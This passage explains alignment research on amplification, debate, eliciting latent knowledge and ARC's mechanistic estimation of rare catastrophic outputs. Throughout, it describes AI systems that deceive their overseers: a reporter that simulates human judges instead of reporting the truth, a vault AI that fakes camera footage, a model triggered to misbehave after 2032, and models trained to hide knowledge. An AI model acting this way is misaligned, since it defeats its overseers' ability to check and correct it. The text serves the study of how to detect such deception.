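If Arthur ran the vault, Hugh would only have to say whether locking the inner door now is a good idea, without ever defining what it means to keep a diamond safe for fifty years. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a carelessly written goal may work against its owner and hide it. Arthur also has no reason to resist a change to its design that Hugh approves of.

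Hugh has to choose his rating scale carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.995, and a crossing where the bridge collapses 0, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the higher-rated detour.

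Yudkowsky doubted that the scheme would be so forgiving. In a comment on Arbital, a website that explained such ideas, Christiano traced the objection to how a system would generalise when predicting a human. Arthur has to learn from examples what Hugh approves of, just as the vault system has to learn about diamonds, and Arthur can learn the wrong thing in the same way.

Another, simpler problem is that the proposal fails Christiano's requirement of competitiveness. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so at chess it plays moves that Hugh thinks are good, and anyone who wanted to win would use a different machine. Letting Arthur search more actions doesn't help, because Hugh will rate some of them highly by mistake, including some whose descriptions manipulate him. The overseer should therefore be smarter than the agent, but no person is smarter than a superhuman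 agent.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's answer was to build the overseer out of a person and the AI itself:

1. Train a model, $A_0$, to imitate a person's answers to questions that don't take long.
2. Give the person a harder question and many copies of $A_0$. The person splits the question into easier ones, puts those to the copies, and combines their answers. (Christiano calls this amplification.)
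3. Train a new model, $A_1$, to give the team's answer directly. (This is distillation.)
4. Replace the copies of $A_0$ with copies of $A_1$ and repeat.

If $H$ is the person, each round produces

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big).$$

To judge a plan for the vault, the person might ask one copy which machines the plan operates, another whether any of those machines can alter the camera feed, and a third what happens to the locks if the power fails. If the person asks ten such questions each time, a perfect $A_1$ does the work of 11 people, $A_2$ the work of 111, and $A_3$ the work of 1,111. The team overseeing each new model includes many copies of the previous one, so the team should always be a little smarter than the model it is training. Christiano hoped that alignment would then carry over from round to round, as in a proof by induction.

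Errors build up quickly in a tree of this kind. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a tree of 100 answers contains no error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

and for 1,111 answers it is about one in 70,000. To get all 100 answers right 99% of the time, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Some errors won't affect the final answer, and the person can ask for checks. Putting each question to three copies and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.03%, which raises the 37% to 97%. But that calculation assumes the copies fail independently, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. Distillation adds errors of its own in every round, and the next round builds on them.

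### Yudkowsky's objections

MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* contains objections Yudkowsky wrote in March 2018, along with Christiano's replies. One objection was that aligned parts don't necessarily make an aligned whole. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, each member of the team works for a day and passes messages to others, and nobody sees the whole task. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In John Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man can't make the room's restaurant orders match his own taste. Likewise, he argued, kind people who carry out the steps of a program they don't understand can't make the program kind.

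He backed this up with a challenge. Suppose the workers start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day. How could a team of them invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus, without blindly operating a larger mind?

Christiano replied that his argument didn't assume that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he would start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that don't add any. He agreed that aligned workers could still carry out an unaligned optimisation, and that the scheme would then fail. He thought the disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be split into pieces that the workers understand, and he suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks. His reply answers the general objection but not the challenge,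 since he didn't explain how the workers would arrive at calculus.

Yudkowsky did like the scheme's use of imitation. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would contain no such extras. But imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. Developers could build a program that beats the Go master Shūsaku long before they could build one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. They would therefore need a dangerously capable AI before they could start using the scheme. An imitation that merely passes for human wouldn't help either, because it could still do anything that a human can't detect.

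Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker model's thinking could spot hidden side effects, and that other methods could find the situations in which a model behaves terribly, or show that there are none. If either was impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. If both worked, an imperfect imitation could make many mistakes without becoming misaligned. This is also his best answer to the build-up of errors, because honest mistakes don't combine into a plan to harm anyone, although they do make the team less useful, which is a serious problem for competitiveness.

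They also discussed cost. Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and checking them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky calculated how slowly this might catch a cheat. Suppose a dishonest predictor gives a planted message a probability of one in a million. To do so, it has to lower the probability of everything else by one part in a million, so each ordinary check multiplies its odds by 0.999999. Reducing the odds a thousandfold takes

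$$\frac{\ln 1000}{10^{-6}} \approx 7 \text{ million}$$

checks, each of which uses a day of someone's thinking. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor. He had become pessimistic about huge collections of predictors anyway. He agreed that nobody could afford to run a million times slower than their rivals, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

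Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce an aligned and powerful AI unless its users already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted most of the individual difficulties but not this conclusion. He thought nearly all of them would also affect any other approach, and that work on decision theory or logical uncertainty amounted to "procrastinating on the key difficulties". Yudkowsky said he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that aligns a general AI, and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. The exchange makes a strong case that amplification didn't work as it stood in 2018, but a much weaker one that nobody could repair it.

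### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a close relative of amplification, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person chooses the winner. When the systems disagree about a step, they argue about that step, so the person follows one path down the tree instead of reading all of it. In the tree of 1,111 questions, this path passes through only four. In an idealised model with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments can still get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

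Real debaters can't search without limit, so a dishonest one can present a long argument with a single flaw that is too hard to find. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still lose, because it can't say which step is wrong.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Two years later they addressed the hidden flaw with a new version, in which one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that depends on every one of 100 uncertain steps probably isn't stable.

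This removes a long-standing weakness of recursive debate, but it concerns questions that the debaters can settle by breaking them into smaller ones. By 2020 Christiano had begun to worry about facts that no such process would reveal.

### Information that nobody can check

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) considers a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The model may predict well because it represents what she is thinking, but people can only check what she says, not what she thinks. He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on checkable information also reports it correctly as a by-product. He calls all other information inaccessible.

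*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem with an example from astronomy. A society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network then accurately predicts positions many days ahead. The society can check every predicted position, but the network could contain something equivalent to the law of gravity without anyone in the society learning about gravity.

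In a story in *My research methodology*, amplification fails because it only lets people think for longer, and they need knowledge that training discovered and thinking can't reproduce. An AI watches a vast number of videos, and training finds a model of physics good enough to predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. The search that found this model was too large to divide among assistants, and its intermediate results were too numerous to store. Developers who refuse to use the model will fall behind those who do, but those who use it may get a plan in which off-screen computers tamper with the cameras, and their assistants have no way to query the model about those computers.

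The disadvantage could be large. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on a few easily measured numbers. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and it would do no research, because the tests would not detect these losses in time. People who could ask their AI systems only about checkable quantities would be in the same position. To do well, they need one particular quantity to be accessible, namely how good their situation really is, whereas an AI could use everything it knows to pursue influence as long as *some* goal that benefits from influence is accessible.

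Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough on its own, though he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available. He didn't think MIRI had an answer either, and described its approach as despair plus a hope of finding another way to build powerful AI.

### Imitative generalisation

In Christiano's next proposal, people decide how to generalise, rather than leaving it to the training procedure. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photos equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "it's a husky if the bottom of the picture is white". A network might learn either rule, but almost anyone who read both would choose the one about the dog.

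Imitative generalisation searches for a set of written instructions, $z$, that people find plausible and that lets them predict the known labels. If $x_i$ is a photo, $y_i$ its label, and $P_H$ the probability that a person would assign, the search looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big].$$

The sum measures how well someone using the instructions would predict the labels, and here the two rules tie. The first term measures how believable the instructions were initially. If people consider the dog rule 1,000 times as likely as the snow rule, the dog rule wins by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. People can't judge every candidate, so a model learns to imitate their judgements during the search. People then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. Because the final model trains on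 the new photos, there is no distribution shift.

This approach depends on instructions that people can understand and that contain everything a network would have learned. A guide to dog breeds might meet both requirements, but nobody knows how to write one for protein folding. The instructions could include a neural network with labels on its parts ("this unit responds to pointed ears"), but then people have to judge whether the labels are correct.

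Christiano used his story about a model that describes the world in atoms as a counterexample to this scheme. Anyone can read the camera's data straight from the atoms, but sentences explaining which atoms make up the diamond would be additional claims. If people gave those sentences a probability of one in 1,000, including them would lower the formula's score by 6.9 without improving the predictions of the video, so the search would leave them out. People would then have a perfect forecast of the video but not know how to find the diamond among the atoms, which is the ontology identification problem again.

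### The translator and the simulator

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu framed this obstacle as a research problem of its own, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK): how to train a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers can't check. In their version of the vault, a predictor takes a plan and forecasts the video that would follow. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train the reporter on thefts simple enough for people to be sure what happened.

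Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the forecast video alone. Both answer "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when the video shows an empty stand. If a thief has faked the picture too well for anyone to notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

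If people have labelled 10,000 training questions correctly, the human simulator and an honest reporter that knows the truth both score 10,000. If people got 50 of the labels wrong, the human simulator repeats those errors and still scores 10,000, while the honest reporter scores 9,950. Mistakes in the labels therefore push training towards the wrong reporter, and labels without mistakes don't push it towards either.

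The three researchers don't define knowledge. They consider only blatant failures, such as when the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because it has predicted a convincing fake, and the reporter answers that the diamond is there.

One possible fix is to get better labels from someone who knows what happened. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers think only of 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates these observers now gets the answer wrong, as the developers intend. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses gets every training question right. It fails later, when the AI uses some fact about transistors that no human would think of.

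AI assistants could teach people new science, but this helps only if people can learn as fast as the predictor does. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may find knowledge with far less effort than it takes to explain that knowledge to people. For example, a system that explained why each protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicted the shapes. Developers with a limited budget would then still face a reporter that simulates the best-informed human they could afford.

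Since better data might not be enough, Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters for the computation they use. The penalty was meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator, which has to work through a whole human picture of the world to answer a single question, than on the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But translation may take more computation as the predictor gets larger, while simulating a human may not. If the predictor had $10^{13}$ internal variables, the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer even a simple question, and the simulator could end up using less computation. The researchers thought this counterexample left more hope than the others, because a cleverly chosen set of hard questions might still let the translator use less computation than the simulator.

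Another penalty applies when the reporter uses results that the predictor computes late. The predictor must compute that the diamond is gone before it can compute what the camera will show afterwards, so an honest reporter needs only the earlier results. The counterexample is a thief who disables the camera first, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. The reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by reporting what people will believe.

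People could also compare answers across cases. If two thefts are almost identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, it is probably simulating a person. To avoid detection, such a reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible comparisons, and answering truthfully might be easier. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way to cheat would always remain, but they called their argument for this "very far from watertight".

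None of the fixes met the worst-case standard. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance that the next year would bring enough progress to change the group's overall view of the problem. The group first thought the hard part would be finding *any* training objective that favours the translator. After weakening the simplest counterexample in several ways, they were no longer sure that the problem had a core difficulty.

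In early 2022 ARC held a public contest for new proposals. It received 197 entries, gave 32 of them prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000, and paid out \$274,000 in total, including smaller awards. Several entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI. ARC objected that the reporter could give a person the misleading answer and hide the useful information in its choice of words. Entrants found ways to make a bad reporter's task harder, but none of them solved the problem.

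### A proof that feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. The two can differ because a system can be honestly mistaken. But if a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers then looks like a good way to train honesty.

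If the evaluator who assigns rewards makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally will be dishonest and simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a dishonest system is still possible. Any training method that doesn't favour one system over another when both do equally well in training may produce the simulator.

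The second result shows only what may happen. It gives no probability, and real training methods aren't indifferent. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than a system's behaviour, such as inspecting its internal workings. But Friedl and colleagues assumed that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which removes the problem of translating between atoms and diamonds. Good feedback still didn't guarantee honest answers, so ontology identification can't be the whole difficulty.

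### Testing ELK on real models

Experimenters have asked the more modest question of whether anyone can extract knowledge that current models have but don't report. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true, without using any information about which statements were true.

Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues then trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that computes an answer from the model's internal activity, and tested it on prompts containing Bob. Their best probe scored 89% on a scale where 0% means no better than the false answers and 100% means as good as on truthful prompts. It scored 75% when the questions were also harder than those used to fit it. That drop seems too small to be a switch to human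 simulation, but the questions were far easier than the ones ELK is about.

In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets that more closely resemble the vault example. In each, several measurements indicate success, and a detector has to distinguish real success from tampering with the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

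Later, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A second AI, the auditor, then tried to discover the secret with various tools. Prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model finish it, were the most effective, and worked better than looking inside the model. The result is encouraging for audits of current models, but it suggests that the concealment was a fairly shallow habit that a different opening could interrupt. A human simulator has no such habit, because it isn't holding back an answer it would otherwise give.

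*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate personality inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of training a separate program to decode it. *MechELK* (2026) searches the internal activity of three openly available models, the largest being Llama-3-70B. Its tests include 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods and 1,200 factual questions for quirky models. Its main score is the share of extracted answers that match the truth, so the researchers must already know the truth to compute it. On these questions, a method that extracted "what a well-informed person would say" would score just as well as one that extracted what the model believes, and nobody could tell the two apart.

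*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get past this limit by telling the model during training how good its evaluator is. The model learns how answers should change as oversight improves, and after training its users ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. This may well help with mistakes that better evaluators catch. But no ideal evaluator took part in training, so the method relies on the model extending the trend in the intended way. The model could instead extend it to the most thorough human evaluator, who checks all 100 known weaknesses but doesn't know about the transistor trick.

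*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that must state its hidden assumptions in ordinary language and give them probabilities. It distinguishes between the claim that something is so and the claim that a person would say so, which is the difference between the translator and the simulator. Training favours statements that improve the system's predictions and penalises plausible excuses that don't fit its other probabilities. The proposal is only meant as a partial solution, for knowledge that the system can put into words. Christiano and colleagues worried most about the rest, because they thought future models might do much of their thinking in messy ways that match no human concept. A sincere statement of that thinking in plain English might not exist.

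After the contest, ARC began looking for a method that needs no translation. The developers would try to detect whether the diamond appears on screen for the usual reason, without asking the model what it believes about the diamond.

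## Predicting a model's behaviour from its weights

ARC uses the term mechanistic anomaly detection for checking whether the diamond appears on screen for the usual reason. The usual reason might be that the AI locked a door, the thief never reached the stand, and the camera filmed what was there. If a program could extract that explanation from the network's weights, developers could check each new plan against it.

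This requires explaining networks that no person understands, in a form that a computer can use. Much of ARC's research since 2022 has been about what such an explanation would be.

### Arguments that fall short of proof

ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, and mathematicians often rely on weaker arguments. For example, a number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$, or about 1 in 14 near one million. If the primality of $n$ had no bearing on that of $n+2$, both would be prime for about 1 in 190 values of $n$ there. The sum of these probabilities over all $n$ is infinite, which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, called "twin primes". Mathematicians have long found this argument convincing, although it isn't a proof.

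The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Taking this into account corrects the estimate, and allowing for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on also corrects the figure for twin primes, to about 1 in 145. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument of this kind gives a best guess that a better argument can change.

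In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general framework for reasoning that treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A neural network is a mathematical object, so the framework might also explain what networks do.

This hope depends on every surprising pattern in a computation having an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this the no-coincidence principle, a name it took from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, a reversible circuit with five input bits rearranges the 32 possible inputs. A random rearrangement would leave every input in place with probability $1/32!$, or about one in $10^{35}$. Someone who found a long circuit that left every input in place would therefore look for a reason, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the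 first.

The principle is a conjecture, and a former ARC researcher has pointed to the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. The researcher reported in 2025 that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but that ARC had found no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture was false or that everyone had missed its explanation.

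### An average that needs no samples

A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a model's behaviour derived from its weights, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme, says that ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is not to extrapolate from observed behaviour, whether of the whole model, one of its neurons, or anything built from them. The essay illustrates the rule with a problem in number theory.

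The Liouville function $\lambda(n)$ is $+1$ if $n$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so $12 = 2\times2\times3$ has three and $\lambda(12) = -1$. The task is to estimate the average up to $N = 2^{30}$, or about a billion:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda(n).$$

Someone could compute $\lambda$ for 10,000 random numbers and average the results, which would give a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Alternatively, they could presume that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely and that the values are independent, and answer zero without computing anything. A sum of $N$ independent values of this kind is typically about $\sqrt N = 32{,}768$ away from zero, so the error in the average is about

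$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N} = 2^{-15} \approx 0.00003.$$

This is more than 300 times as accurate as sampling.

A mechanistic estimator may also use values it has computed. Suppose 5,100 of the 10,000 numbers are $+1$ and 4,900 are $-1$. The sampling estimate is then 0.02. The mechanistic estimate adds the known surplus of 200 and keeps the guess of zero for all the other numbers, which gives $200/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000002. The mechanistic estimator can choose the 10,000 numbers at random, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

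For the size of the sum, the presumption turns out to be sound. The Riemann hypothesis, for which AI helped to find a proof in November 2026, is equivalent to the statement that for every $\delta > 0$ there is a constant $C$ with

$$\Big|\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda(n)\Big| \le C\,N^{1/2+\delta}\quad\text{for all } N.$$

The average therefore shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The hypothesis doesn't give a value for $C$, so it gives no figure for $N = 2^{30}$, though a computer can easily add up a billion values.

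Before the proof, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) overstated what the Riemann hypothesis implies when it wrote that the values' independence would follow from it. The sequence $+1, -1, +1, -1, \dots$ has even smaller sums, but each value determines the next. Liouville's values aren't independent either. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so $\lambda(2n)$ is always $-\lambda(n)$. The proof shows that such dependencies don't build up into a large sum, which is all the estimate of $S$ needed. But if the question is how often $\lambda(n)$ and $\lambda(2n)$ agree, presuming independence gives an estimate of one half, when in fact they never agree. ARC claims that when a presumption fails like this, there is always a further argument that would repair the estimate.

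### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is hard to beat because its accuracy depends on the number of samples and the spread of the results, not on how complicated the model is. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted it as a benchmark. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle. In its simplest form, this is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as random sampling, on average over random models of a given kind. The intuition is that choosing what to check should work at least as well as checking at random.

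Trained models aren't random, so for them the estimator gets an explanation $\pi$, a string of data that describes the model's structure. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$, where $c$ fixes the question and $x$ is a random input. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$

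$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and $G$ may take about as long as running the model that many times. The question $c$ is included because, if there were only one question, $\pi$ could simply contain the answer.

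Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, although a simple argument suggests 50%. About 10,000 random samples would be enough to detect the difference. The explanation might be that only the first ten bits matter. There are then only 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% heads would be an ordinary result for 1,024 coin tosses. $\pi$ therefore has to describe the role of the ten bits, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume that half of the rest output 1, which gives about a quarter of the squared error of 512 random samples.

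An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so in a stronger "train and explain" version, a second algorithm builds $\pi$ while the model trains, in about the same time. Training would then cost developers roughly twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. Most interpretability research aims to help people understand a model partially, while ARC wants complete explanations for an algorithm to use. No human would need to understand $\pi$, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

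ARC also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as $1/n$ after $n$ samples, so the cumulative error, $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps its cumulative error finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

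### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC cares about averages mainly because the probability of a catastrophe is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. Low probability estimation means estimating this probability when the event is too rare to turn up in samples. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to fool it by changing the dates on its newspaper articles, but a capable model might spot an inconsistency and carry on behaving well.

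Searching for a bad input can fail completely. Cryptographic hash functions are easy to compute but hard to run backwards. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 40 zeros. A search may not find such an input in a reasonable time, but anyone who sees the rule in the model can estimate that it applies to about one input in $2^{40}$, or one in a trillion.

Hilton, Gabriel Wu and others at ARC tested several estimators on language models with one to four layers and around a million parameters. The event that stood in for a catastrophe was the model choosing a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. This happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, depending on the word. Each estimator could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers ran each model about a billion times to measure the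 true rates.

ARC's best method that used the models' internal activity took the activity just before the output, split it into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turned 100,000 samples into ten billion combinations, and a sorting trick kept the computation manageable. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the target word and then corrects for the bias. Because the method used only the last layer and started from samples, this result is weak evidence against mechanistic estimates. But ARC learned from the work that even tiny trained models were too hard, and its researchers went back to networks with random weights.

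### Cumulants in a random network

ARC's first success in 2025 was with a single-layer network, where the task was to estimate how often all the outputs are positive at once. The method also worked for related problems, such as random logical formulas, but networks with several layers were harder.

A multilayer perceptron is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. If a sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. The average input to a neuron in the next layer can then be calculated from the weights without running the network. For example, if that neuron adds three times the output of one such neuron and subtracts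 twice the output of another, its average input is $0.40 \times (3-2) = 0.40$.

To continue, the estimator needs a measure of how widely the new sums vary and whether they tend to be high together, which cumulants provide. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. Cumulant propagation starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer from the layer before. The weighted sums are easy to handle because cumulants combine by simple rules, but ReLU requires an approximation.

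Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out how many orders the estimator has to track. With $n$ neurons in each layer, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error proportional to $1/n^K$. This gets expensive, since 256 neurons have about 17 million third-order combinations. But the higher-order cumulants have a regular structure that allows compact storage, and with this the method takes

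$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{steps, compared with}\ O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{for sampling.}$$

In theory, mechanistic estimates are therefore better by a factor of $n$. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers, and polynomials in place of ReLU, for small enough errors.

The analysis also showed that some terms need more careful treatment than others. The covariance between two different neurons usually shrinks as the network gets wider, so rough approximations do little harm. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink. The theory led Wu and colleagues to add corrections for terms of this kind before anyone had seen the method fail. When they removed the corrections, the error stopped falling with width, as they had predicted.

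In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other work.

The method did even better on rare events. Wu and colleagues gave their mechanistic method about as much computation as 5,695 samples and used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic method had an error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million. They also trained a small network to copy a random one, using mechanistic estimates in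 place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stops being random as it learns.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd organised a contest in which outsiders wrote programs to estimate a random network's average outputs from its weights, within a fixed budget of computation. Any method was allowed, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. AIcrowd planned to rank the final entries on networks that nobody had seen.

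In the warm-up round, the networks were 256 neurons wide with 8 hidden layers, and the leading entries appeared to combine third-order cumulants with small trained networks. The organisers raised the number of layers to 32 for Phase 1, where the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a Phase 1 entry that ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's ordinary sampling benchmark. Such an estimate isn't mechanistic, because it still depends on the chosen inputs being representative of the rest.

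The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, to make cumulant methods more competitive. This should help if, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, their method's error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The ratio $L/n$ was 1/32 in the warm-up, 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. With $K = 3$, the bound would be 512 times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

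Phase 1 doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since there may be a better mechanistic method that nobody entered. But ARC chose random networks because they should be the easy case, and even for these the known methods work well only when the network is wide compared with its depth.

### From an estimate to a safer model

ARC's plan for using such estimates has four steps:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it forms in the weights.
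2. Record that structure as an explanation that the estimator can use.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophe over a suitable range of inputs.
4. Train the model to reduce this estimate until it is acceptably small.

The third step needs a catastrophe detector, a program that decides whether an output is catastrophic. It could be a group of trusted AI models that spend a long time investigating each case. Developers couldn't practically run the detector on every decision, but they could analyse it together with the model as if the two were a single network.

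Suppose the vault's AI has learned to replace the picture whenever it can write to the camera feed, and to lock the doors otherwise. It had no access to the feed during the 10,000 training thefts, so its record is perfect. An estimator given a description of this rule could calculate how often the rule would lead to a fake picture. To train the AI against that estimate, the developers would need a range of imaginary situations in which it has *some* chance of getting access, but they wouldn't need to produce a single convincing example.

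Hilton suggests the same approach for the model that waits for 2032. Testers who don't know which details would convince it can randomise the president's name and everything else they are unsure about. Inside the network, three neurons might each check one clue, with bad behaviour following if all three fire. If each fires once in a million inputs and they are independent, the probability is

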